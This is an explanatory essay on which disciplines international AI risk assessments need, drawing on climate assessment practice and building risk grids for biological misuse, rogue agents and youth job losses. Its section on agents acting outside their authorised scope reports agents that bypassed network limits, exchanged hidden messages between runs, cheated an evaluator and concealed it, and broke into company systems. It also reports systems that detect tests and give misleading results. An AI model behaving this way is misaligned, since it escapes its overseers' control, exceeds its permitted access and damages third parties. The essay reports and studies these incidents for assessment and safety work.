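# Which Disciplines Should Assess the Risks of Advanced AI: Lessons from Climate Assessment

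## What international scientific assessments are, and who makes them for AI

An international scientific assessment is a structured judgement by a group of experts on what existing research shows about a policy question. The experts do no new research for it and prescribe no policy. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published them since 1990. Two bodies now make them for advanced AI. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit in Britain in 2023. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel), which began work in 2026.

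Both bodies draw heavily on computer scientists, but their questions extend well beyond computing. Economists are needed to judge whether AI will push down young workers' wages, microbiologists to judge whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen, and psychologists and political scientists to judge whether it can shift a vote. Each of these disciplines has its own training, methods and standards of proof. An epidemiologist who sees a rise in some harm asks for a comparison group, a machine-learning researcher wants a benchmark that others can rerun, and a lawyer looks to the statute and earlier cases. An assessment that lacks experts from a discipline can still include conclusions on that discipline's questions, but nobody working on it would notice if those conclusions were weak.

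### What an assessment does

Different groups approach the question of whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons in different ways. A research team might study part of it by giving some novices a chatbot and others only a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets in a laboratory. A company about to release a model runs a narrower safety test, which covers only that model and informs one decision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after such tests in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices, and released them with additional safeguards. A policy adviser recommends action, such as a law requiring DNA-synthesis firms to screen their orders.

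Assessors read the experiments, test results and other available evidence, judge how strongly the evidence as a whole supports a conclusion, and state where that support ends. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary report that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but added that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The Panel did not base either statement on experiments of its own.

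The main purpose of an assessment is to judge what the findings amount to. A literature review can simply list findings, but assessment authors must reach a judgement even when studies conflict or hardly exist. In AI, this work is led partly by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he told an event in New York in September 2026 that what scientists know about AI risks is distinct from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, and that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

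The ban on policy advice is harder to follow than it looks. The IPCC's work is meant to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the UN Panel's mandate copies this wording almost exactly. Yet the Panel's preliminary report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which is a mild recommendation by a UN body in favour of the UN. Experts who assess how well a policy works will always come close to giving policy advice, and a rule in the mandate probably cannot do more than keep them aware of this.

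### The IPCC and IPBES

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, which meet in plenary to set the budget, agree the outline of each report and elect a Bureau of 34 scientists to run each cycle of work. The scientists who write the reports are volunteers who do the work on top of their ordinary jobs, without pay from the IPCC.

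The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) divides its authors into three working groups. The first covers the physical science of the climate, the second covers impacts and adaptation, and the third covers mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions or remove greenhouse gases from the air. Disciplines divide roughly the same way, with physicists and atmospheric chemists mostly in the first group, ecologists, geographers and health researchers in the second, and economists and engineers in the third. Each group publishes its own report, a synthesis report then combines them, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The 2021 physical-science report took 234 authors about three years and cited more than 14,000 publications. Governments commission each report and, at the end, approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line.

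IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity and ecosystem services, was established in 2012. Its main structure follows the IPCC's, with member governments, a bureau and unpaid authors, but it has no standing working groups. Its members commission a separate assessment for each topic, such as pollinators (2016) or invasive species (2023), and each assessment has its own mixed team. A Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 people, five from each UN region, oversees the science. IPBES also accepts the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities as evidence alongside published research, which the IPCC has done far less.

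### The idea of an "IPCC for AI"

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for an IPCC for artificial intelligence in March 2018, and that December France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. In 2020 they and 13 other founding members instead launched the Global Partnership on AI, which ran projects and expert groups but never produced regular assessments. The idea came back after the release of ChatGPT. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a body for AI modelled on the IPCC, and a month later Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, both technology executives, argued for one in the *Financial Times*. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the expert report that Bengio chairs. Around the same time, the UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI. According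 to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the advisory body's final report in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. UN member states took up the proposal that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

### The International AI Safety Report

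Seventy-five experts contributed to the first report under the Bletchley mandate, an interim version published in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. A year between editions then seemed too long, so the team published two shorter updates that autumn. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), dated 25 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, ahead of the summit in India.

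More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, in very different roles. A team of a little over 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. This panel is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's governments, but the resemblance is limited because, as Bengio and colleagues state, it gave "technical feedback only". The writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate, and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. The secretariat is split between the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

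The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. Bengio and his colleagues confined it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. They did so partly to complement broader work such as the UN Panel's. Eight risks remain:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
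- biological and chemical risks
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- labour market impacts
- risks to human autonomy

The cut reduced the need for lawyers and environmental scientists. The report still needed expertise from outside computing, because for at least half of the items on that list, the harm occurs in labour markets, laboratories or people's minds.

### The UN Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, from an open call, for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and their backgrounds range from core technical AI to policy and ethics. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Under the resolution, they write an annual report, which they present at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all countries. They may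 also write thematic briefs whenever they think an issue needs one. The mandate excludes military uses of AI.

Governments have less control over the Panel's text than over the IPCC's. They appointed the members, but the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Whether that is a strength depends on what one thinks assessments are for. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He says institutions that balance these needs badly lose authority. The Panel's formal rules favour scientists' independence.

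The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026. The FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the Panel's press release of 1 July (2026), the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The official page for the *Preliminary Report* adds that the next annual report is to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

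The members had about three months, during which they held one three-day plenary in person and over 60 virtual meetings. The result covers seven domains, from AI science to child safety, with 386 references. It expresses what the members call a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point. They described it as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, most of which was still to come.

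Near the end of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: economy-wide productivity, the labour market, chemical and biological misuse, environmental costs, the global supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and effects on individuals and societies. Computer scientists could not settle any of these on their own. Some of the gaps exist because nobody has done the studies, while others may look wider than they are because few people who worked on the report knew the studies. Readers cannot tell from the report which gaps are which.

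The Panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covered an incident that July in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release announcing the brief, repeats an old warning from researchers that people could lose control of an AI system when its goal is not the one its makers intended, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. Bengio said all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The members distinguished what the incident shows from where such mechanisms might lead in more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control. They also looked at safety practice in other high-risk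 sectors, such as aviation and medicine, so even a brief on a computing incident drew on knowledge from outside computing. As of early October 2026, neither AI body appears to have published anything since.

The Panel presents its preliminary report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It may be the first with such a broad scope and a UN mandate, but the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites, had already appeared in an interim version and two full editions. The two bodies also share people, so policymakers should not count agreement between them as two independent opinions. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the Panel, and the machine-learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Report and members of the Panel.

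### What does not carry over from climate

The IPCC can work in cycles of six or seven years because the science it assesses changes slowly. Most of the physics in its 2021 report still holds. AI changes within months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, a six-year cycle would span between ten and eighteen doublings. The trend is unlikely to continue undisturbed for that long, but even in the ten months between the preliminary report and the Dialogue of May 2027, the tasks would become roughly three to six times as long.

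Annual reports and briefs are a sensible answer, and the Panel published its first brief about ten weeks after the incident it covered. But some disciplines produce evidence faster than others. Benchmark scores arrive within days of a model's release, while evidence on employment takes years to gather and longer to reconcile. So far that evidence conflicts: the Panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, and effects near zero in Danish data. Whoever its members are, a body that reports every few months will therefore tend to have fresh evidence from computing and old evidence from other disciplines.

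The other difference is that companies hold much of the evidence about AI. National weather services and space agencies collect most climate observations, and the large modelling centres publish their runs for anyone to analyse. According to the Panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess.

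The shortage goes beyond technical test results. The companies also hold the records that psychologists, economists and public health researchers would use to study what people ask chatbots and what happens over months of conversation. Some developers publish aggregated usage patterns, but the Panel found no common standard for analysing them while protecting users' privacy. A psychologist who joins an author team to judge how chatbots affect mental health has to work with what the companies have released and what outsiders have collected without their help.

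## Working out which disciplines a risk question needs

Whether an author team needs that psychologist depends on the question it has to answer. A list of risks is little help in choosing disciplines. In September 2025 Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University noted, in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, that the MIT AI Risk Repository had grown to 1,600 entries in seven domains. Organisers cannot recruit authors for every entry, and a domain name such as "misinformation" leaves open whether they should look for computer scientists, psychologists or election lawyers.

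Organisers can work out the disciplines in four steps:

1. Write down the policy question in the words of somebody who has to decide something.
2. Trace the causal chain from the AI system to the harm, one event at a time.
3. At each link, ask what assessors would have to know and which field has methods for finding it out.
4. Enter the answers in a coverage grid, a table that sets each link against the disciplines able to study it.

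The wording in step 1 matters a lot, because two questions that would both appear under "biological risks" in a table of contents can need different disciplines. "Can a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen?" gives a chain with one link, which a machine-learning researcher and a microbiologist can assess together. "Should a health ministry spend more on detecting outbreaks because of AI?" gives a chain that runs from the chatbot to the hospital ward, and most of the people who know about its later links have never tested a model.

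For step 3, a practical test is to ask somebody from the field to describe a study. If a sociologist can say what data she would collect, what she would compare and which result would change her mind, she belongs in that row. If nobody from any field can, the organisers should keep the row and mark the question as open. People in every discipline have opinions about AI, so without a test like this the grid will fill up with disciplines that can offer only opinions.

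People also tend to draw the parts of a chain they know best in the most detail. A computer scientist might give training, testing and deployment a link each and then put "societal harm" in a single box, while a labour economist might do the reverse. It is safer to have people from two or three fields draw the chain separately and then merge the results. Organisers should also keep the same grid for each edition. Fournier-Tombs wants the UN Panel to assess risk in a way it can repeat each year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a policy has had any effect.

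### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

The IPCC's breakdown of risk is a useful check on whether a chain is missing a link. The IPCC attributes climate risk to a hazard, the exposure of people or things to it, and their vulnerability. Its 2021 and 2022 reports added the response. With a cyclone, the storm is the hazard, everyone on the coast is exposed, and people in flimsy houses with no means of leaving are the most vulnerable. Sea walls and evacuation plans are responses, which may fail or cause harm, for instance when a wall encourages people to build behind it. Meteorologists study the storm, geographers the coastal population, engineers and sociologists the houses and the people in them, and economists and political scientists how governments respond.

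Organisers can tag each link of an AI risk with one of the four words to see quickly whether they have stopped at the hazard, where a team of computer scientists is most likely to stop.

But the division fits AI badly in several places. Unlike a cyclone hitting a sea wall, someone misusing AI looks for weak points in the defences, and a capable agent may too. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results in them. Each new safeguard may therefore change the behaviour that hazard researchers are measuring, so they have to work with the people who study the response from the start.

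Exposure is also hard to determine, because only some AI risks depend on how much a country uses AI. Fournier-Tombs writes in The Global Observatory that a country without much AI adoption does not have much AI risk. This is roughly true of job losses, but it is false of an engineered pathogen, which could spread through a country where nobody uses chatbots. It is also false of cyberattacks, since Hugging Face did not need to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break into its systems.

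Climate scientists also have long records from which to estimate how often severe storms strike, but nobody has such records for AI agents that escape control. With jobs, people disagree about whether software that lets a firm hire fewer juniors is a hazard, since it saves the firm money and may benefit its customers. The four words are therefore best used as a checklist. Insurers multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability to put a figure on flood risk, but most of the inputs for a similar calculation about AI do not exist.

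### A novice seeking help with a biological weapon

Suppose a government asks how much AI adds to the danger that an untrained person causes an outbreak, and what would reduce it. The grid might look like this:

| Link | What assessors must know | Disciplines with the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants to do it (hazard) | How many people try, and what stops them | Security studies, criminology |
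| A model gives usable help (hazard) | Whether safeguards hold, and whether the answers are right | Machine learning, microbiology |
| The novice succeeds in the laboratory (hazard) | Which steps need hands-on skill that text cannot supply | Microbiology, sociology of science |
| The novice obtains materials (hazard) | How well suppliers screen their customers | Security studies, law |
| The agent reaches people and spreads (exposure, vulnerability) | Transmission, immunity, crowding | Epidemiology, immunology |
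| Health services detect and contain it (response) | Speed of detection, stocks, public cooperation | Public health, political science |

Machine-learning researchers contribute to one row, and even there they need a microbiologist to judge whether the model's answers are correct. Laboratory trials that compare novices with and without a chatbot provide evidence for only the second and third rows.

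The other rows matter because the expected number of deaths per year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths that a success causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI triples the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If two people a year make an attempt, the expected rate rises from one success every 500 years to one every 167. If a hundred people a year try, it rises from one every ten years to about one every three. The microbiologists would report the same tripling in both cases. A government needs somebody who studies terrorism to tell it which case is closer to the truth, and an epidemiologist to tell it whether a success would cause five deaths or five million. The factors also affect each other, because a chatbot that makes success look easier may increase the number of people who try.

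The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faces an extra restriction on this grid. Its mandate excludes military uses, and it interprets that exclusion as also covering chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Its report therefore discusses misuse by non-state actors. A lone novice clearly falls within the mandate, but a group that receives materials or training from a state is harder to classify. Security scholars on the Panel would have to leave out evidence that their colleagues elsewhere regard as part of the same subject.

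### An AI agent acting outside its authorised scope

This looks like the case that falls most fully within computing. The policy question is what governments should require of companies that train, test and run agents. The Panel's September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face incident has the most useful material for a grid.

The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the break-in as one of a series of events between May and July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that the company had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into some of OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's, without a person directing each step. The Panel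 relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

| Link | What assessors must know | Disciplines with the methods |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pursues a goal that nobody assigned (hazard) | How training produces such goals, and how often | Machine learning |
| It finds a way round its limits (hazard) | What it can do with the tools and access it has | Machine learning, cybersecurity |
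| Several safeguards fail together (vulnerability) | Whether one cause can defeat them all | Safety engineering |
| Staff leave gaps or miss warnings (vulnerability) | How deadlines, habits and authority affect care | Organisational research |
| Other organisations suffer damage (exposure) | Who is connected to whom, and what a breach costs | Cybersecurity, economics |
| Somebody stops it, reports it and answers for it (response) | Which duties exist, and whether people fulfil them | Law, safety engineering |

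Bengio said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to study the first two. The environment is, in practice, a company's network, staff and rules.

The machine-learning rows are still essential, because a safety engineer who assumed that agents fail the way valves do would misjudge how greater competence affects failures. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage in which the Panel's members distinguish two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more competent system will do so less often. But when an agent's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning "can instead strengthen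 the unwanted behavior".

A machine-learning researcher could just as easily misjudge the safeguards. According to the passages in Common Dreams, network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once, and the Panel's members conclude that developers need to combine several layers of protection. Safety engineers would agree, and would then ask whether the layers are independent. If each of four layers misses one attempt in ten, and they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. But if a single cause, such as a rushed launch, weakens all four so that each misses half the attempts, one in 16 gets through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The one-in-10,000 figure is even less believable when an agent is searching for gaps, because it can keep trying until it finds a route where all four layers are weak.

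*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) takes a systems-engineering view, discussing AI agents alongside failures of older automation such as Tesla's Autopilot and the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX shows how many fields one technical failure can involve. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and 346 people died. A programmer could explain the software, but to explain the crashes, investigators also had to study Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and how the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing.

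There is little evidence so far on the organisational row. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw safety reports on 12 launches, attributes the recent mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He may well be right, but this is one former employee's account in a magazine essay. An organisational researcher would want interviews with people who disagree with him, records of who approved what, and a comparison with laboratories that had fewer incidents.

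For the response row, the Panel's members looked at other high-risk sectors. In the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Panel member Qinghua Lu says that people in cybersecurity, medicine and aviation learned to control risky systems by reporting incidents, letting independent outsiders examine them and using several layers of protection. She adds that these practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. The Panel's summary of the brief also mentions nuclear power, and presents all these approaches as options for decision-makers without recommending any.

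The comparison depends on how well the assessors know the other sectors. In The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, an executive of the airlines' trade association says that final reports come out for only about half of the accidents that states investigate under international rules. Safety advocates blame a shortage of qualified investigators and, in some cases, political sensitivity. Aviation has a reputation for publishing what went wrong, so a team of computer scientists could easily recommend its rules without knowing how many final reports are missing. The shortage of investigators and political sensitivity would probably affect AI incidents sooner, because few investigators outside the companies understand the systems and governments treat the systems as strategic.

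Incident reporting also needs disciplines beyond computer science. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate of about 8% is not a failure rate for products on sale. The writer wants a common format for near misses that records the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Computer scientists can supply much of this information, but deciding what counts as a boundary is partly a legal matter. Safety researchers can also contribute, because they know from other industries how quickly people stop reporting when they expect punishment.

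Incident counts mean little without a shared format. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, and that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. The two figures evidently cover different things. The Panel's members point out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Epidemiologists and statisticians who run disease surveillance have dealt with this problem for decades, so they would be a sensible addition to the last row of the grid.

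Legal questions are already pressing. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has subpoenaed OpenAI, and ITWeb quotes him as saying that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not commit cyberattacks, during testing as well as in use. It is uncertain whether courts will agree, because laws against computer intrusion usually require that a person meant to gain access, and in this case no person directed the steps. According to Eurasia Review, new American guidance treats uninstructed "control incidents" separately from attacks that an adversary directs, but the guidance is voluntary.

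Assessors can also learn from exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025, in which participants worked through a loss of control at an AI laboratory. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. An exercise can show that nobody knows whom to call, which takes no expertise in machine learning to find out, but it cannot show how likely such an event is.

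### Job losses among young workers

Suppose a finance ministry asks whether it should subsidise first jobs because of AI. Very little of the chain lies inside a computer:

| Link | What assessors must know | Disciplines with the methods |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do tasks that juniors do (hazard) | Performance on real work, including checking and repair | Machine learning, occupational research |
| Firms adopt it and hire fewer juniors (exposure) | How hiring compares with similar jobs that AI does not affect | Labour economics, management research |
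| Some young people lose more than others (vulnerability) | Who has savings, contacts or another route into work | Sociology, labour economics |
| People miss the experience that makes them senior (vulnerability) | How workers learn on the job, and what could replace it | Education |
| Governments, schools and unions react (response) | Which subsidies and training schemes work | Economics, education, political science |

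The second row is the hardest to fill, because employers hire fewer young people for many reasons, including high interest rates and overhiring a few years earlier. Labour economists have spent decades developing ways to separate such causes, but American and Danish data still support different conclusions.

Sociologists and education researchers would ask about things that an employment rate does not measure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that technology can create jobs, and says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. That is somewhat reassuring about the economy as a whole, but those jobs appeared over seven decades, and a person who is 22 now needs a job this year. The Panel's members also say that new work is not automatically broad-based or of high quality. An economist may be right that total employment has held up, and a sociologist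 may also be right that graduates without family connections cannot start their careers. The ministry needs to hear both findings before it decides on a subsidy.

### The UN Panel's seven evidence gaps

The same exercise also works backwards, starting from the seven areas in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The gaps below come from the Panel's report. Matching fields to them is a judgement, and a specialist might move an entry or two.

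| Gap | What is missing | Disciplines that could close it | Part for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up, and the value of new goods and services | Macroeconomics, economic history, official statistics | Small |
| Labour market | The shape of the effects, especially for early careers | Labour economics, sociology, education | Small |
| Chemical and biological misuse | The extent of the risk, and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic | Microbiology, chemistry, security studies, epidemiology | Moderate |
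| Environment and resources | Standard measurements across AI's whole life cycle | Environmental science, energy engineering, hydrology | Moderate |
| Global supply chain | Full effects, from mining to disposal | Economic geography, trade economics, labour sociology | Small |
| Governance instruments | Evidence that they work in practice | Law, political science, policy evaluation | Moderate |
| Individuals and societies | Cumulative effects, and how they pass from persons to societies | Psychology, sociology, political science, anthropology | Small |

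None of the seven is mainly a question of computing. Computer scientists can contribute substantially to three of them by testing what a model tells a would-be poisoner, measuring the energy a computing task uses, and checking whether a technical safeguard works. Even in those three, what is missing usually lies outside computing. The Panel's members counted over 40 types of governance instrument, some with no measurement tools and others with tools that measure only inputs. To find out whether a law changed what companies did, researchers have to compare companies or countries covered by the law with others that were not, as policy evaluators routinely do.

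Better benchmarks would narrow the gap between productivity forecasts, for example, only a little. The Panel's members say that the forecasts diverge mainly because economists assume different rates of adoption and different amounts of new work. They add that current evidence covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks better than it covers entirely new products. Computer scientists can help forecast what AI will be able to do, but economists and statisticians would still have to find out how fast firms adopt it and how to value new services.

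An assessment still needs computer scientists. The Panel describes its list as examples, and elsewhere in the same report it names large technical gaps. Capabilities are increasing faster than the ability to measure them, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, and tests on single agents cannot detect risks that emerge when several interact. Those problems need machine-learning researchers above all, and including them would have made the list look more balanced.

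However, the Panel's plans are consistent with the table. Possible subjects for further briefs include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, courts and financial markets. For most of these, a computer scientist would be a useful second author.

### Narrow or broad

Covering so many disciplines takes time, and some people think an assessment of advanced AI should stay narrow. They argue first that the technical subject is hard enough already. Systems change within months, much of the best evidence is unpublished, and a large report can give each technical question only a few pages. Robinson says the industry has not even defined alignment, the training of AI to respect human values, let alone mastered it. If so, a team of specialists could easily spend a year on alignment alone.

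The fullest proposal for dividing the work comes from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's Martin School held in July 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could do everything. They wanted the UN to produce broad reports on risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. A separate body led by independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. They named the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts for this second body, and suggested that the two bodies share advisers and observe each other's meetings.

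Their reasons were partly political. Many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most extreme risks, and a report that ignored those benefits would lose their support. The Irish representative on the advisory panel of the first Safety Report had already complained that its tone was "excessively negative". But Pouget and colleagues also feared that each extra topic would slow the work and give governments more to disagree about.

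Two bodies now exist, though they have not divided the work in this way. The UN Panel has the broad scope that the proposal gave to the UN, but it reports annually and governments do not help write the text. Pouget and his colleagues advised against a purely technical process led by scientists under the UN, because they thought it might dilute the material on risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments taking part. The Panel is broader than that, so the warning applies only in part. But its first brief was about loss of control, the kind of subject they wanted to leave to the other body.

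In 2026 the International AI Safety Report took the narrow view and cut its second edition back to emerging risks. The same year, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for technology, argued for breadth on the UN page for the preliminary report. He writes that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, and that elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and widen inequality. If he is right, tests of the technology alone cannot show a government what will happen in its own country.

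A broad scope does not guarantee that an assessment will use many fields well. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Panel for smoothing over disagreements that forty experts from different disciplines were bound to have. It also objects that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about capabilities. The second criticism somewhat supports the narrow view, since correcting for a company's choice of benchmark takes deep technical knowledge.

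The strongest objection to the narrow view is that technical findings alone do not show how large a harm will be. In the British tests, agents crossed a boundary in 10 of 122 runs. A government that learns this still does not know how many such agents companies will deploy, what access they will have, how quickly anyone will notice a breach or how much harm it will do. Defenders of a narrow report can fairly answer that without the tests nobody would know that agents cross such boundaries at all. Both points are right, so a narrow report needs at least a few people who can trace the steps from a test result to the harm that might follow.

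The argument also tends to confuse the number of topics and governments involved in a report with the number of disciplines working on each topic. Pouget and his colleagues worried about topics and governments, and both do slow a report down. The Panel, however, drew on the experience of several other industries to study a single incident and still published its brief quickly. Organisers who want a fast report can drop topics, but dropping the engineers, lawyers and organisational researchers from the remaining topics will probably save little time, and the report will lose the people who know most about how an agent's behaviour turns into harm.

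## Counting the disciplines an assessment covers

A coverage grid shows organisers which disciplines an assessment needs. Outsiders usually find out which disciplines it includes by counting either its authors, each assigned to a field, or the works they cite.

Counting authors by discipline is quick with a list of names and biographies, but deciding who counts as an economist is harder. The test could be a doctorate in economics, a job in an economics department, or the papers someone writes now. People who have changed fields, as many who work on AI have, are classified differently under each rule. Even a careful count cannot show whether the economist on the team knows much about the question. For example, a specialist in exchange rates would count as an economist on a report about young workers but would not be much help with it.

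A reference count shows which fields the team drew on, so it reflects the assessment's content more closely. But a reference counts once whether it supports a main conclusion or an aside, and authors can cite a field without understanding it. Neither count shows what the authors left out. If law makes up 5% of the references, they may have ignored most of the relevant legal research or cited nearly all of it.

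### The representation ratio

To judge that 5%, a reader has to know how much legal research there was to cite. The representation ratio is a field's share of an assessment's references divided by its share of the relevant literature:

representation ratio = (field's references ÷ all references) ÷ (field's publications ÷ all relevant publications)

Suppose psychology supplies 12% of a report's references and 8% of the publications on the report's subject. The ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, so the authors cited psychology 1.5 times as often as they would have by picking from those publications at random. If psychology supplied 4% of the references, the ratio would be 0.5.

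A field can have a high ratio and still take up little of the report. A field with 0.2% of the literature and 0.4% of the references has a ratio of 2, but in a report with 500 references that is only two papers. The ratio also depends heavily on which papers are counted as relevant literature. If a wider search raises psychology's share of the literature from 8% to 16%, its ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.75, even though the report has not changed.

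### What counts of the IPCC found

Much of the criticism that the IPCC neglects social science goes back to studies of its Third Assessment Report, from 2001. Bjurström and Polk (2011), in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, analysed that report's references by field. The natural sciences, above all the earth sciences, strongly dominated the references, and economics dominated those from the social sciences. Bjurström and Polk argued that the bias begins in the research community and that the IPCC carries it over into policy.

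Bjurström and Polk also examined whether the fields mixed. *Climate change and interdisciplinarity* (2011) analyses 6,417 references to the 96 journals that the report used most, measuring co-citation, or how often the same text cites two sources together. In a well-integrated subject, work on the atmosphere and work on the economy would often be cited together. They found that research on the physical world, living things, the human body and society stayed clearly separate, and that most mixing was between neighbouring fields. Experts recruited from every row of the grid may therefore write competent chapters without drawing on each other's work.

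David Victor, a political scientist, was a coordinating lead author for the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation, which means he helped run one of its chapters. In 2015 he pointed out that nearly two-thirds of the 35 people in that role came from economics, particularly resource economics, and that he was the only political scientist. Of the 64 coordinating lead authors of the report on impacts and adaptation, fewer than a third were social scientists, and about half of those were economists. Victor had a stake in the result because he was arguing for more people from fields like his, but the author lists are public and anyone can repeat his count.

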